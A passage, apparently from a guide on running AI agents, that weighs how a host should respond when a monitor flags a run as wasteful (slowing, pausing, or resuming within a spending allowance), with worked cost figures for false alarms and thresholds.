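| Stop, then resume within an allowance | A short delay and some repeated work | The allowance |

A mistaken warning does little harm, but the value of a warning depends on how quickly someone responds. Suppose an agent takes one step every 20 seconds at 50 cents a step, and the person on duty responds after two hours. By then the agent has spent another $180. If the host had slowed it to one step every five minutes, it would have spent $12. Slowing would also delay a legitimate run, but it wouldn't discard the run's work.

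Pausing prevents further spending while a person decides, so it suits runs that would be expensive to lose. It suits scheduled work less well, because a run that pauses at midnight may wait until morning. The owner should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. Letting the run continue after an hour without a reply only delays the waste, while stopping it means that every unanswered false alarm ends a run that should have continued.

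Resuming automatically within an allowance avoids the wait and can make a tight threshold affordable. Suppose the company in the example gives each interrupted run a small further allowance, so that each of the tight setting's 200 false alarms costs $1 instead of $8. The expected daily cost falls from $1,720 to $320. The 4.5 wasteful runs detected each day might use another $3 each, adding about $14. If 10 of the legitimate runs can't show progress within the allowance and the host stops them, at $8 each, that adds $80. The total is about $414 a day, compared with $550 for the loose setting that stops runs immediately.

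The saving depends on a reliable test of progress, which research and debugging runs often lack. For those runs, the owner could set a larger allowance or ask a person to approve the next allowance.
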